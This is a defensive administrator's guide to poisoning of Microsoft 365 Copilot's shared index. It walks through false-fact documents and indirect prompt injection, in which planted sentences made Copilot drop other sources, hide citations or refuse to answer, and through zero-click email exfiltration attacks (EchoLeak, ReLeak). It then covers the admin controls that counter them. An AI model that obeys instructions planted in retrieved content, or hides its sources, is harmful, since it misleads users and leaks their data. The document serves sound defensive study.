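# Defending a company's shared AI search index against poisoned documents, and investigating and cleaning up after one

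## How a shared index is poisoned and what an administrator controls

Workplace assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot answer employees' questions using the organization's own files, messages and mail. The language model behind such an assistant, a program trained to generate text, contains no information about a particular company's suppliers or sales figures. For each question, the assistant fetches relevant passages from a searchable store of company content and gives them to the model with the question. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and the fetched passages grounding data, because the model bases its answer on them. The store is a shared index because it serves many employees.

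Anyone who can add text to a shared index can influence the answers colleagues receive. A poisoned document is an indexed item that someone wrote or altered to make the assistant give wrong answers or follow an attacker's instructions. The harmful text is in a file that an administrator can in principle find and delete. The model itself is unchanged, unlike in the older practice of poisoning training data, which alters the model's parameters.

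### One question, from file to answer

In this invented example, a company has 4,000 staff and 1,200 SharePoint sites. (SharePoint is Microsoft's service for storing and sharing files, and a site is a shared space with its own permissions.) Staff ask Copilot 40,000 questions a day, and Copilot retrieves ten passages for each, so about 400,000 passages a day reach the model. A contractor with editing rights on one site saves a short Word file there, in which they write that a supplier has changed its bank and give their own account number as the supplier's new one. A week later, a clerk in accounts payable asks Copilot where to send the supplier's next payment.

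1. Microsoft has already indexed the file by then. According to Microsoft's documentation of the index, every tenant (one customer organization's separate share of the cloud service, run by its own administrators) has an organization-wide index of its text-based SharePoint files, among them Word, PowerPoint, PDF and OneNote files. A separate user-level index covers a person's mailbox and the documents that person works with. The indexing software turns text into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together.
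2. The clerk's question goes to the index as a search. Copilot looks for matching words and also for passages whose vectors lie near that of the question, so a file about "remittance details" can turn up for a question about "where to pay".
3. The clerk's permissions limit the results. Microsoft describes the search as "security trimmed": only content that the clerk already has the right to open can become grounding data.
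4. Copilot joins the passages to the clerk's question and sends the combined text to the language model, which writes an answer.
5. Before the answer appears, Copilot runs what Microsoft calls post-processing, which includes further searches and checks for security, compliance and privacy. The clerk then sees the answer, normally with links to the files behind it.

The permission check in the third step covers only whether the reader has access to the file. It doesn't depend on who wrote the file or whether a contractor should be announcing a supplier's bank details. If all 4,000 employees can read the site, the contractor's file can be used in answers to any of them. A misleading file on an ordinary shared drive harms only the people who find and open it. An assistant's search finds the file for them, and they may not know it exists unless they look at the citation.

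Where the contractor saves the file affects whether it enters the organization-wide index. Microsoft states that a sharing link that works for everyone in the organization does not by itself put a file in that index; the file is added only to the user-level indexes of people who open the link. A file on a widely readable site can be indexed without anyone opening a link. According to its documentation, Microsoft indexes new files daily on sites that two or more people can reach through the site's own permissions, and it indexes changes to files already in the index immediately. An attacker who edits an existing, trusted file may therefore get false text into answers sooner than one who creates a new file.

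### False facts and hidden instructions

Poisoned documents come in two kinds, and much of the later work depends on telling them apart. One kind, false-fact poison, contains only untrue statements. The contractor's notice is an example. It is addressed to human readers and would mislead them in the same way if they read it themselves.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant reads, and the model obeys them as if the user had given them. For example, the contractor could add a line telling the assistant to ignore all other records for this supplier and to leave the source out of its answer. Microsoft (2025) notes that attackers can hide such text from people with white letters on a white background or with non-printing characters, but that the attack needs no special format and can use a plain text file. Elsewhere the company calls the technique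 a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA.

Injection works because, in the fourth step above, the question and the retrieved passages reach the model as one run of text, with no dependable boundary between the user's request and the contents of a file. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *ConfusedPilot* that a ban on following instructions in retrieved text would also block legitimate requests. For example, an employee might ask for a summary of last season's sales report written according to the company's own tutorial on summaries, which requires the model to follow the tutorial's instructions.

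An injection classifier, a separate model that labels text as containing an injection or not, could detect the contractor's second version but not the first, which contains only a false notice of changed bank details. That notice has the same form as a true one, so only someone who knows the supplier's real account can tell them apart. Limits on what Copilot reads work on both versions because they don't depend on the wording.

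Microsoft counts a successful injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as the theft of data or an action that the user did not intend. The company argues that people give text to a model in order to influence its output, so influence alone is not a flaw. A wrong account number in an answer steals no data and triggers no action by Copilot, and the payment goes astray only when the clerk acts on it. An administrator would be unwise to assume that Microsoft will treat such a case as a flaw in the product.

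### The 2024 tests on Copilot

RoyChowdhury and colleagues, most of them at the University of Texas at Austin, tried both kinds of poison on Copilot for Microsoft 365. They filled a SharePoint drive with documents generated from HotpotQA, a public question-and-answer dataset, and illustrated the attacks with a fictional company. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a memo that reports strong sales of fleece jackets and recommends expansion. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, saves a fake memo that gives lower figures and recommends closing the region. Bob, the sales director, can read both memos and asks Copilot how the jackets are selling.

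The attack failed when it used only false figures. Copilot presented both memos, with links to each, and Bob would have seen that they contradicted each other.

Eve then added a sentence to her memo saying that it "trumps all other documents" and that nobody should cite any other. Copilot's answer now drew only on her memo and did not mention Alice's. The sentence had the same effect at the beginning, middle or end of the file. Copilot still linked to Eve's memo, so Bob could have checked who wrote it. In the next variant, Eve asked that her memo not be cited "for privacy reasons", and Copilot gave her version without a link. A reader who sees no source may assume the statement comes from the assistant's general knowledge. When Eve added a sentence marking the contents as confidential, Copilot refused to answer the question, so Alice's genuine memo could no longer be reached through the assistant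 either.

The attacks took effect within minutes, which the team measured by repeatedly asking Copilot the same question and noting when the answer changed. With one malicious file among 100 genuine ones on the topic, the override took effect after 74 seconds; with 50 among 500, it took 406 seconds. Suppressing the citation took 213 to 687 seconds on its own, but only 38 to 107 seconds where an override was already in place. Microsoft's current documentation describes a daily schedule, which would be far slower. The schedule may have changed since the tests, or some other part of the search may pick up new files sooner, so it is safer to plan for a delay of minutes. Eve also didn't need access to every file that her memo displaced. When she could read only half of the 500 genuine files and five malicious files were in place, the override still worked, but took 587 seconds instead of 336.

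Cleanup may require more than deleting the poisoned file. Copilot kept using a file's text briefly after the file was deleted. And if Bob saves the false answer in his own report, the company has a second document with the false figures, under a trusted author's name.

These results show that a commercial assistant, with its protections running, followed a plain English sentence in a colleague's file, but not how often it did so, because the team measured delays rather than success rates. In the dialogues printed in the paper, Copilot's answers combine Alice's dollar amounts with Eve's percentages, which suggests that the dialogues are illustrations more than exact transcripts. The team says on the *ConfusedPilot* website that other systems, built on LLaMA, Vicuna and OpenAI models, behaved the same way, but gives no figures there. One of the five contributors, Mohit Tiwari, runs the data-security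 firm Symmetry Systems and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

The study's results may not apply to today's Copilot. Microsoft has changed both the models and the filters since 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the same tests. The closest later result concerns Copilot in Word. On 28 July 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed that hidden instructions in a Word file could make Copilot alter the document a user was drafting, for example by halving the numbers in a financial report (The Next Web, *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*). The instructions were in tiny white text on a white background. Joos (2026) explains in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Copilot strips out color and font size before it processes a file, so words that no reader would notice reach the model as ordinary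 text.

Måløy's version also spreads. Copilot may copy the hidden instructions into the new document, which can then spread them further. Willison (2026) quotes Måløy's description of this process in *AI Worming through Word*. The Texas team's attack spread false information rather than instructions, and it needed an unsuspecting employee to save a false answer. Microsoft shipped two mitigations during the 144 days between report and disclosure, one of them a model upgrade, but Måløy could still reproduce the attack afterwards, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*.

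Måløy withheld the exact wording, which is responsible but makes the claim harder for outsiders to check. His setting also differs, because a user brings a document into a drafting task, whereas Bob only asked a question and the index supplied Eve's memo. The 2026 work therefore supports the general point that Copilot can still treat a file's text as a command, but we don't know whether Eve's blunt sentence would get past the current filters.

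Google's Gemini has had a similar problem. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes *GeminiJack*, an exploit by the company Noma Security in which one shared Google Doc with embedded instructions made Gemini's search leak months of private emails and documents.

### One document, no instructions

*RAG Poisoning*, which Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity published in August 2024, is evidence that false facts alone can do harm, even though Eve's first memo failed. Sharbat set out to make Copilot name him as the next chief executive of Microsoft.

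His document had to turn up in the search and then lead the model to the answer he wanted. Retrieval looks for text similar to the question, so he put the expected question itself at the top of the file. He then used another language model to write a passage from which a reader would conclude that the answer was "Tamir Sharbat". He put the text in a Word file with the bland name "Microsoft Update". A test user, Jane, shared the file with another, Kris, in the same tenant. Kris never accepted or opened it, but when he asked Copilot who the next chief executive would be, Copilot gave Sharbat's name.

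The answer linked to the file, which showed Jane as its author. Sharbat called this an imperfection in the attack. But a citation is not a sure safeguard. Willison describes another Zenity demonstration from 2024 in which Copilot displayed an attacker's information beside a reference to the wrong source document.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* presents the one-document result as a way to mislead Copilot "reliably", which overstates the evidence, since Zenity Labs showed only one question and one victim. The test does establish that a single file can mislead Copilot without containing any command to the model.

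A bare falsehood succeeded here but failed in the Texas test, most likely because the Texas index also held Alice's genuine memo, which contradicted Eve's. In this test, the tenant presumably held no other document about Microsoft's next chief executive, and the model could not have known the answer from its training. If this explanation is right, planted falsehoods are most dangerous on questions that the organization's own documents answer poorly or not at all.

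The contractor's notice falls somewhere between. It surely competes with old invoices that show the supplier's real account number. But a notice of *changed* details makes the old number look outdated, and a careful human reader might draw the same conclusion. One of the override sentences that RoyChowdhury and colleagues used made nearly the same claim, that its information was the most recent and everything else was out of date, before telling Copilot to disregard the rest. How often the claim would work without that command is an open question. Futurism reported that Zenity has also made Copilot change the recipient of a bank transfer, using an email that the victim never opened.

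### Who controls what

The clerk's employer runs only part of the system that produced the wrong answer. Microsoft divides an AI service into a platform layer, which holds the model; an application layer, which gathers the grounding data and applies safety checks; and a usage layer, which covers people, access and data. For a ready-made service such as Copilot, Microsoft accepts responsibility for the full application stack, including the model's upkeep and the safety systems, according to its *Artificial Intelligence overview*. The customer remains responsible for controlling access, managing its data and reviewing what the assistant produces. They share responsibility for some items, for which the customer chooses the settings and Microsoft enforces them, according to Microsoft's *Copilot and ASD Blueprint overview*.

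| Part of the system | Who runs it | What the customer's administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Microsoft | Report bad answers |
| Copilot's injection classifiers and safety filters | Microsoft | Report bad answers and suspected vulnerabilities |
| Index and retrieval | Microsoft | Exclude chosen sites; no option to switch the index off |
| Permissions | Customer | Decide who can read and who can write on each site |
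| Search scope | Customer sets, Microsoft enforces | Limit Copilot to listed sites, or hide particular sites from it |
| Sensitivity labels and data loss prevention policies | Customer sets, Microsoft enforces | Keep Copilot from using files with chosen labels |
| Logs of questions and accessed files | Customer manages, Microsoft records | Search them, export them, set how long they last |
| Retention and deletion | Customer sets, Microsoft enforces | Remove files and stored conversations, or preserve them as evidence |
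| Use of the answers | Customer | Train staff and require checks before payments |

Some terms in the table are Microsoft's own. A sensitivity label is a tag on a file or email that states how confidential it is and can also apply encryption and usage rights. A data loss prevention (DLP) policy is a rule set by an administrator, used here to block the assistant from processing specified content. Microsoft lists most of these controls in its guide for administrators. Several need a higher license tier or an add-on, so a customer should check what its subscription covers before relying on them.

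The guide presents the site and search controls as remedies for oversharing, where too many people can read a confidential file. A review of overshared data would have little reason to flag the contractor's notice, because it contains no secret. The same settings can still help against poisoning, because Copilot cannot take a false account number from a site it does not search. But the risk of poisoning depends on how many people can write to places that many others read, so the administrator has to choose the sites on that basis.

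Microsoft also argues that permissions limit the damage from an injection, since an attacker working through Copilot can reach only the data that the victim can reach. That is a fair point about stolen data, but permissions help little in the clerk's case, where the harm comes from content the contractor added.

Organizations that build their own assistants have more responsibility and more control. According to Microsoft, a customer using a development platform such as Azure OpenAI designs the application and its prompts and is responsible for its safety systems. That customer can decide which documents enter the index and inspect each passage before the model receives it. A Copilot customer doesn't control the application itself. To deal with the contractor's notice, its administrator can withdraw the contractor's editing rights, hide the site from Copilot, search the logs for answers that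 used the file, and delete the file.

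## Restricting search scopes and using sensitivity labels

The contractor's false notice can reach the clerk only if Copilot's search returns it. SharePoint has four settings that change which sites the search covers, who can open them or how high their files rank. Sensitivity labels let an administrator withhold individual files and emails. Microsoft designed most of these controls to prevent oversharing, so an administrator has to check separately how each one affects false text.

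### An allow list close to retirement

Restricted SharePoint Search lets an administrator create an allow list of up to 100 sites. Organization-wide search and Copilot then ignore most content on other sites. A hub site, which links related sites, counts as one entry and brings its associated sites with it. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* gives the example of a human resources hub that counts as one entry together with its eight associated sites. Hubs therefore let the list cover more than 100 sites, but adding one also admits associated sites whose editors nobody may have checked.

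Whatever sites are on the list, Copilot can still read a user's OneDrive files, chats, emails and calendar. It can also read files from sites the user often visits, files shared directly with the user, and files the user has viewed, edited or created, up to a combined 2,000 recent items. The exception for direct sharing would probably have let through Sharbat's file about the next Microsoft chief executive, which one test user had shared with another who never opened it. An attacker whose site is off the list can likewise share a poisoned file directly with the clerk.

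Companies that don't already use this control can no longer adopt it. According to *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026), Microsoft set 31 July 2026 as the last day to turn it on and will switch it off for everyone on 31 January 2027. Microsoft won't convert existing lists into another setting, so if customers do nothing, their excluded sites may reappear in Copilot's results.

Microsoft recommends replacing the allow list with Restricted Content Discovery, which may cost money. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that the allow list came with ordinary SharePoint Online plans. Restricted Content Discovery is part of SharePoint Advanced Management, which requires either at least one premium Copilot license (or the E7 suite) or a separate plan for every SharePoint user.

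A block list also lets in new sites until an administrator blocks them, whereas an allow list keeps them out until an administrator adds them. The block list therefore gives weaker protection against poisoning, because nobody has yet reviewed who can write on a new site.

### Blocking one site at a time

Restricted Content Discovery (RCD) blocks a single site. Copilot finds SharePoint files by querying Microsoft Search, and the search leaves the files of a blocked site out of its results, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) explains. Copilot then has no passage from the site to give the model. An administrator can set the block in the SharePoint admin center or with one PowerShell command:

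`Set-SPOSite -Identity <site-url> -RestrictContentOrgWideSearch $true`

The same command with `$false` lifts the block. The block doesn't change permissions, so people who know where a file is can still open it. The files also remain in the index, so investigators can still find a poisoned file with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal and internal investigations, after its site disappears from Copilot.

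Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes several exemptions:

- RCD doesn't work on OneDrive, where each employee keeps personal work files.
- A search that a user starts from within the site still returns the site's files.
- Microsoft 365's feed and recommendations can still show them.
- Copilot can still use a document that the user has open, for instance to summarize it in Word.

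The OneDrive exemption leaves the widest gap for poisoning. Every employee can add files to OneDrive and share them, so the contractor could move the notice there and share it with the clerk.

Until this summer RCD also exempted files that a user had recently viewed, edited or shared. Office apps keep lists of such files, and Copilot could use those lists to find them even on a blocked site. Microsoft (2026) announced on 14 July that it would end this exemption. It planned to finish the rollout in late July, but on 4 August it moved the date to late September. Older documentation still describes the exemption, so an administrator should check the tenant by opening a file on a blocked site and then asking Copilot in a new chat about something that only this file contains.

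Office 365 for IT Pros expects the change to have little practical effect and calls the exemption a corner case. That seems right for secrets, since the user had already seen the file. The exemption was more of a problem for poisoned files. A clerk who had once opened the contractor's notice, perhaps without reading it closely, could keep getting its account number from Copilot after the administrator had blocked the site.

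An administrator can also delegate RCD to the people who run each site, who must then give a reason for every change. The audit log records each change and its reason. Delegation makes sense for confidential sites, whose owners have an interest in keeping them hidden. It makes less sense when the administrator distrusts what people write on a site, because the people who run it could bring it back into Copilot's results.

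### Closing a site or promoting it

Restricted Access Control lets only members of groups named by the administrator open a site, with up to ten groups allowed for a site that has no Microsoft 365 group of its own. According to Microsoft, members still need ordinary permission for the site. Ke and Minasyan (2026), in the Microsoft conference slides *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, add that the policy overrides excessive sharing of individual files and applies to Copilot. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was extending the policy to search results across Microsoft 365, which should stop people outside the groups from finding the site's files in a search.

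This policy reduces the number of possible writers as well as readers, because people who can't open a site can't edit it. But it can't restrict editing without also restricting reading. Limiting a site to the 30 people in accounts payable shuts out the contractor and means that only those 30 people can read any false text there. A staff handbook has to stay open to all 4,000 employees, so the administrator needs ordinary permissions that let many people read it and only a few edit it.

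Authoritative sites are the newest of the four settings and the only one that concerns trust directly. An administrator marks a site as an official source, and Copilot then gives its content priority. Microsoft (2026) scheduled a preview for May 2026 and general release for June. The command resembles the one for RCD:

`Set-SPOSite -Identity <site-url> -IsAuthoritative $true`

According to Microsoft's *SharePoint authoritative sites*, a tenant can mark up to 100 sites as authoritative, none of them in OneDrive, and changes can take up to 72 hours to appear. Search results from these sites show the words "From your organization". In *Authoritative Sites in SharePoint*, the systems engineer Asböck (2026) found this indicator in Copilot Search but not in Copilot Chat, where the clerk would ask the question. A marked site may therefore influence a chat answer without the reader knowing.

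This setting could help against the contractor's notice. If the official supplier register is on an authoritative site, its passages should rank above those from a file on a project site. Microsoft describes the priority only in general terms, so it is unclear how far above they would rank. The setting also changes only the ranking and doesn't exclude anything, so the notice can still appear among the passages the model receives.

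The mark applies to a whole site. Asböck warns that everything on the site counts as trusted, "even if someone adds fake information". If the contractor can edit the site that holds the supplier register, the false notice gets the same priority as the register and the same label in Copilot Search. Before marking a site, an administrator needs to know who can edit it.

### Labels on single items

Sensitivity labels apply to individual items, so unlike site settings, they can restrict Copilot's use of a false file without affecting accurate files in the same folder. They can do this through encryption or through a DLP policy that names the label.

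Encryption comes with usage rights for each reader. The VIEW right lets a person read the content, and the EXTRACT right, which Office displays as "Copy", lets them copy text from it. Microsoft in effect treats a Copilot answer as copying. If the clerk has VIEW without EXTRACT, Copilot won't summarize the file but may offer a link to it. If the clerk has both rights, the encryption doesn't keep the file out of answers.

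Many ordinary settings include the EXTRACT right, among them the default Editor permission level and Outlook's Encrypt-Only option. Do Not Forward does not include it. The person who encrypts a file always keeps every right to it. An administrator who wants to keep an encrypted file away from Copilot therefore has to check which rights its label grants.

A DLP policy works whether or not the file is encrypted. The administrator creates a custom policy for "Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat", chooses one or more labels as the condition, and selects the action that stops Copilot from processing the content. According to Microsoft, the policy covers SharePoint and OneDrive files in formats that support labels, and emails sent on or after 1 January 2025. It doesn't cover calendar invitations. Changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

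Such a policy also closes one of RCD's gaps. When a user opens a file with a blocked label in Word, Excel or PowerPoint, the policy turns off Copilot's functions in that app, except for some that don't refer to the file's content.

A sensitivity label on a site or team doesn't pass to the files inside it, so labeling the contractor's site "Unverified" doesn't label the notice stored there. Copilot also doesn't recognize labels from other organizations or labels that protect Teams meetings and chats.

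Copilot Chat also ignores labels and encryption on data that comes from external systems through plugins or connectors. Microsoft downplays this because most such data has no labels, though it names Power BI, its reporting product, as an exception. If a connected source contains false text, labels can't keep that text out of Copilot Chat's answers. Microsoft's remedy is to disconnect the source. DLP policies also can't stop Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions within a Teams channel, from summarizing labeled files.

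### The confidential-email fault of 2026

A label policy can fail without any sign in its settings. In early 2026, many customers learned that Copilot Chat was summarizing emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though the emails had confidential labels and a DLP policy excluded them. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a "code issue" and that other folders did not appear to be affected.

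Microsoft dated the problem from 21 January. Office 365 for IT Pros took this to be the day customers first reported it. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* says it is unclear whether the date refers to those reports or to the update that broke the policy. Microsoft issued an advisory, CW1226324, on 3 February and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault. On 19 February it was still monitoring the fix's rollout to the remaining environments. It later told The Stack that it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers.

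In the same statement, Microsoft pointed out that the emails were the users' own, so nobody saw anything they weren't allowed to see. It also said its data protection policies had "remained intact". This is true only in that the policies still existed, and Copilot wasn't applying them to those two folders.

The fault would have done little to help an attacker who emailed poisoned content, because the sender's copy stays in the sender's own mailbox and the recipient's copy arrives in a folder that the fault seems not to have affected. The incident still matters because an administrator who uses a label to withhold a false file relies on the same kind of policy, and the policy's settings would not show that it had failed.

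Office 365 for IT Pros ran a check that any customer can copy. Its author sent a labeled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. By then the fix had arrived, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. An invented name helps because the email is Copilot's only possible source for it.

An earlier test of the same kind had a different result. It used a preview version in 2025, and files rather than emails. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* describes three documents created for the test, all about cryptocurrency rules in Iceland and each citing a made-up regulation. Two had labels that the DLP policy blocked. Copilot found only the third, whose label the policy didn't cover, and its answer didn't reveal that the others existed. Microsoft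 now states that blocked items can still appear among an answer's citations.

A visible link to a false notice is a real weakness, since a clerk who follows it can read the wrong account number. A visible link is only a minor problem when the file is a secret.

### Readers and writers

A serious objection to using any of these controls against poisoning is that they protect secrets from readers, whereas the clerk needs protection from what other people write. The tools that help an administrator decide where to apply the controls also focus on protecting secrets. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025) describes a weekly risk assessment of a tenant's 100 most active sites. The assessment counts sensitive files, checks for links that are open to everyone, and shows how many people use the files.

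An administrator who follows a confidentiality review exactly could make false facts more dangerous. The review would probably put RCD on the finance site, because it holds account numbers, and leave the general project sites searchable. Copilot would then still find the contractor's notice but not the genuine supplier register. Hiding the register removes the kind of contradiction that exposed Eve's false figures in the Texas test. Nobody seems to have tested this on Copilot, but it follows from how the two memos competed.

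The controls can still help despite this objection, but the administrator has to choose sites by who can edit them as well as who can read them. A rough way to do this is to multiply the number of people who can edit a site by the number who can read it. The result is the number of pairs in which one person can put text in front of another through Copilot. The figures in this table are invented for the example company.

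| Site | Editors | Readers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts payable | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Staff handbook | 6 | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| Contractor's project | 60 | 4,000 | 240,000 |
| Company noticeboard | 4,000 | 4,000 | 16,000,000 |

On widely read sites, edit rights deserve more attention than read rights. A review for confidential content would start with accounts payable, which has the fewest editor-reader pairs, and would find no problem with the noticeboard, which holds nothing confidential. Yet anyone with a company account can edit the noticeboard and reach all 4,000 employees. If the administrator limits editing there to ten people, the number of pairs falls to 40,000 and every employee can still get answers from it. Limiting readers instead would defeat the purpose of a noticeboard.

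On the contractor's project site, limiting the readers makes more sense, because few people outside the project need its files. With only the 60 team members as readers, the number of pairs drops to 3,600. This count is crude because it treats every editor as an equal risk. An attacker who stole the account of one of the handbook's six editors would still reach the whole company.

Microsoft's permission reports are a reasonable place to start a review of who can edit sites, although they are meant to show who can see what. According to Ke and Minasyan, the reports can cover about a million sites and identify those open to large groups. The administrator can then check who may edit each of the most widely readable sites.

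The group "Everyone except external users" needs particular care. SharePoint's default settings let all staff read a site if this group is in the site's Visitors group, and normally edit it too if the group is in Members. Despite its name, the group also includes contractors who have regular company accounts.

The administrator can ask site owners to review access to their sites. Microsoft designed these requests to find people who can see too much, so the administrator should add a question about who still needs write access. On sites that the whole company reads, someone other than the owner should check the answer.

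Old sites are easier to protect. SharePoint Advanced Management can detect inactive or ownerless sites, contact whoever is responsible and, if nobody replies, archive the site or make it read-only. Microsoft intends this as housekeeping to improve Copilot's answers, but a read-only site also stops accepting new text, while its existing files remain available to contradict false information elsewhere. For an old site with reliable records, read-only access is therefore a better choice than RCD, as long as someone reviews recent changes before locking the site.

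### A label as a quarantine mark

An administrator can also use a label to record doubt about a file. Suppose the company creates a label called "Unverified", without encryption, and adds it to a DLP policy for Copilot. People can still open and discuss a file with this label, but Copilot can't use its text in an answer. Once someone has checked the file, they replace the label with an ordinary one.

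This suits places where unconfirmed documents arrive routinely, such as a library for supplier paperwork. SharePoint lets an administrator give a document library a default label, so new files there can start out as "Unverified". A label on the whole site would not work, because the files don't inherit it. An investigator can also apply the label to a single suspicious file to keep it intact but out of AI answers.

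Sensitivity labels have limits as a way to quarantine files because they were designed for another purpose. An attacker won't label their own file, and someone who can edit a file can often change its label too. A policy based on labels also misses text in formats that can't carry them. Quarantine therefore works best against outside documents and honest mistakes, and helps against a hostile insider mainly after someone has found the file.

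Users may also see a standard message that Microsoft has introduced for when a DLP policy restricts content in Copilot. Microsoft advises help desks to explain that this isn't a malfunction. In a quarantine, the message has some value as a warning, but it might prompt a curious user to look for the missing file. The label's description should include a note that the contents are unconfirmed, so that anyone who opens the file sees why it was restricted.

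Even without a DLP block, a label might also help investigators trace false information into new documents. When Copilot creates new content from a labeled file, the new document can inherit the label. Microsoft says the inherited label replaces a lower-priority one, even if a person applied that one by hand. In the Texas team's scenario, Bob could save Eve's false figures in a report under his own name. If Eve's memo had been labeled "Unverified", a report that Copilot drafted from it could have inherited the label, and an investigator could have searched for it later. Text that Bob retyped would presumably lose the label. This suggestion is based on how inheritance works, and it would need a trial before anyone depended on it.

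### Choices for the example company

The company with 4,000 employees can't start using Restricted SharePoint Search now, so it has to rely on blocks, permissions and labels. Suppose its reports show that everyone can read 180 of its 1,200 sites. The contractor's project site is one of them, because its creator set it to public without much thought.

The administrator first limits access to that site to the project team. The clerk is not on the team, so Copilot is no longer permitted to retrieve the notice for the clerk. The administrator can also apply RCD to the site until its owner has corrected the permissions. Microsoft intends RCD for this kind of temporary use, though a large site may take some time to drop out of the results.

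The supplier register, by contrast, should stay available to Copilot, which needs it to answer the clerk's question. A reviewer checking for oversharing would suggest hiding the register because it contains confidential account numbers, but Restricted Access Control is the better choice. It keeps other departments out and lets Copilot continue using the register for accounts payable. The administrator reduces the register's editors to five people before marking the site as authoritative, because the reverse order would give priority to whatever the current editors had written.

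Among the remaining sites, the administrator finds 90 old project sites that hundreds of people can still write to. Microsoft warns that overusing RCD leaves Copilot with less material and can make its answers inaccurate or incomplete. If the administrator put RCD on all 90 sites, and they had supplied 2 percent of the 400,000 passages that Copilot retrieves each day, 8,000 passages a day would have to come from other files, some of them less relevant. An engineer who asks why a past project rejected a material might get no answer, or one based on a single document that Copilot can still find.

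A smaller set of sources is also easier to poison, which is why hiding the supplier register would be a mistake too. So the administrator makes 70 of the old sites read-only and uses RCD only on the 20 that hold drafts and duplicates. Before the change, project staff write down a few questions that those 20 sites help to answer. If the answers get noticeably worse afterwards, the administrator can remove RCD from individual sites.

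These choices block the route that the contractor used, but they don't block email. Neither RCD nor Restricted Access Control on a SharePoint site affects a message that tells the clerk about a supplier's new bank account, and the sender is unlikely to label it "Unverified". Microsoft has a separate DLP rule for email from outside the organization, which doesn't depend on the sender adding a label.

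## Excluding content written outside the organization

The contractor needed a company account and editing rights to put the false notice into SharePoint, but someone sending an email needs only the recipient's address. Copilot's user-level index covers the recipient's mailbox, so Copilot can use the email's text in an answer even if nobody has opened the message. The permission check doesn't stop this, because employees are allowed to read their own mail.

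A single email usually reaches fewer people than a file on an open site. A message to the clerk can affect only Copilot's answers to the clerk, whereas the contractor's notice can affect its answers to all 4,000 employees. But an attacker can just as easily email all 30 people in accounts payable, or a mailing list that accepts outside mail. The administrator can limit who edits a site but not who emails the company, so the practical defense is to keep Copilot from using outsiders' mail.

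### EchoLeak and ReLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email could make Copilot leak confidential data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's publications. An attacker could get the email past Microsoft's injection classifier by wording it as an ordinary business request to the recipient. When the recipient later asked Copilot about internal matters, Copilot would retrieve the email together with company data and follow the email's instructions to write confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The recipient's browser would load the image automatically, and the request would carry the data to the attacker through a Microsoft Teams service that Copilot's security settings allowed.

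The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the recipient would have seen at most a broken image. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim made it public on 11 June 2025. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The exploit worked on a commercial product, but Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

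The same team, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, published three more attacks on 3 December 2026. Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) presents them as successors to EchoLeak. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) describes the opening steps all three share. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email while working on a legitimate request, treats the text as instructions, and discloses confidential information. The recipient doesn't have to read the email.

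According to *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian trade-press report (Antipov, 2026), the attacks differ in how the data leaves the company. One again uses an image, but sends the data through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Another uses an Office or PDF file that Copilot creates. In Cato's tests, Microsoft's servers sent out the data while processing that file, one to eight minutes after the conversation ended. The remaining attack breaks out of the code interpreter, an isolated environment where Copilot runs programs and which, according to Microsoft's documentation, allows no outgoing network traffic.

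Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft released fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, so the last flaw fixed stayed open for between 87 and 109 days after Cato reported it. Cato knew of no affected customers when it published.

A rule excluding outsiders' mail would have kept Copilot from retrieving the attacker's email in EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks. Without the email, Copilot has no hostile instructions to follow, so the defense doesn't depend on the classifier recognizing them or on blocking the attacker's route for sending data out. Antipov notes that Copilot could still treat instructions from untrusted sources as part of its task, despite the changes Microsoft had made since EchoLeak. Neither Antipov nor Nexo Causal reports testing the attacks with such a rule turned on, so its expected effect is inferred from how the attacks work.

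These attacks steal data, but the rule would also keep false information out of the clerk's answers. For example, it would exclude an outside message that merely announces a supplier's new bank account.

Reddy and Gujral also suggest a milder remedy, in which the assistant puts external text between tags and the model is instructed never to follow commands inside them. This would keep useful mail available, but it would depend on the model following that instruction, and only Microsoft could add the tags to Copilot.

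### Microsoft's rule for external email

Customers can exclude external email with the same kind of DLP policy that blocks labeled items. The administrator selects email from outside the organization as the condition, instead of a label. The rule is off by default, so external email stays available to Copilot unless an administrator turns the rule on.

According to Microsoft, the rule compares the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, with the tenant's accepted domains. These are the domains the company has set up for its own email. A message from any other domain counts as external. The rule doesn't inspect the message body, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording the text.

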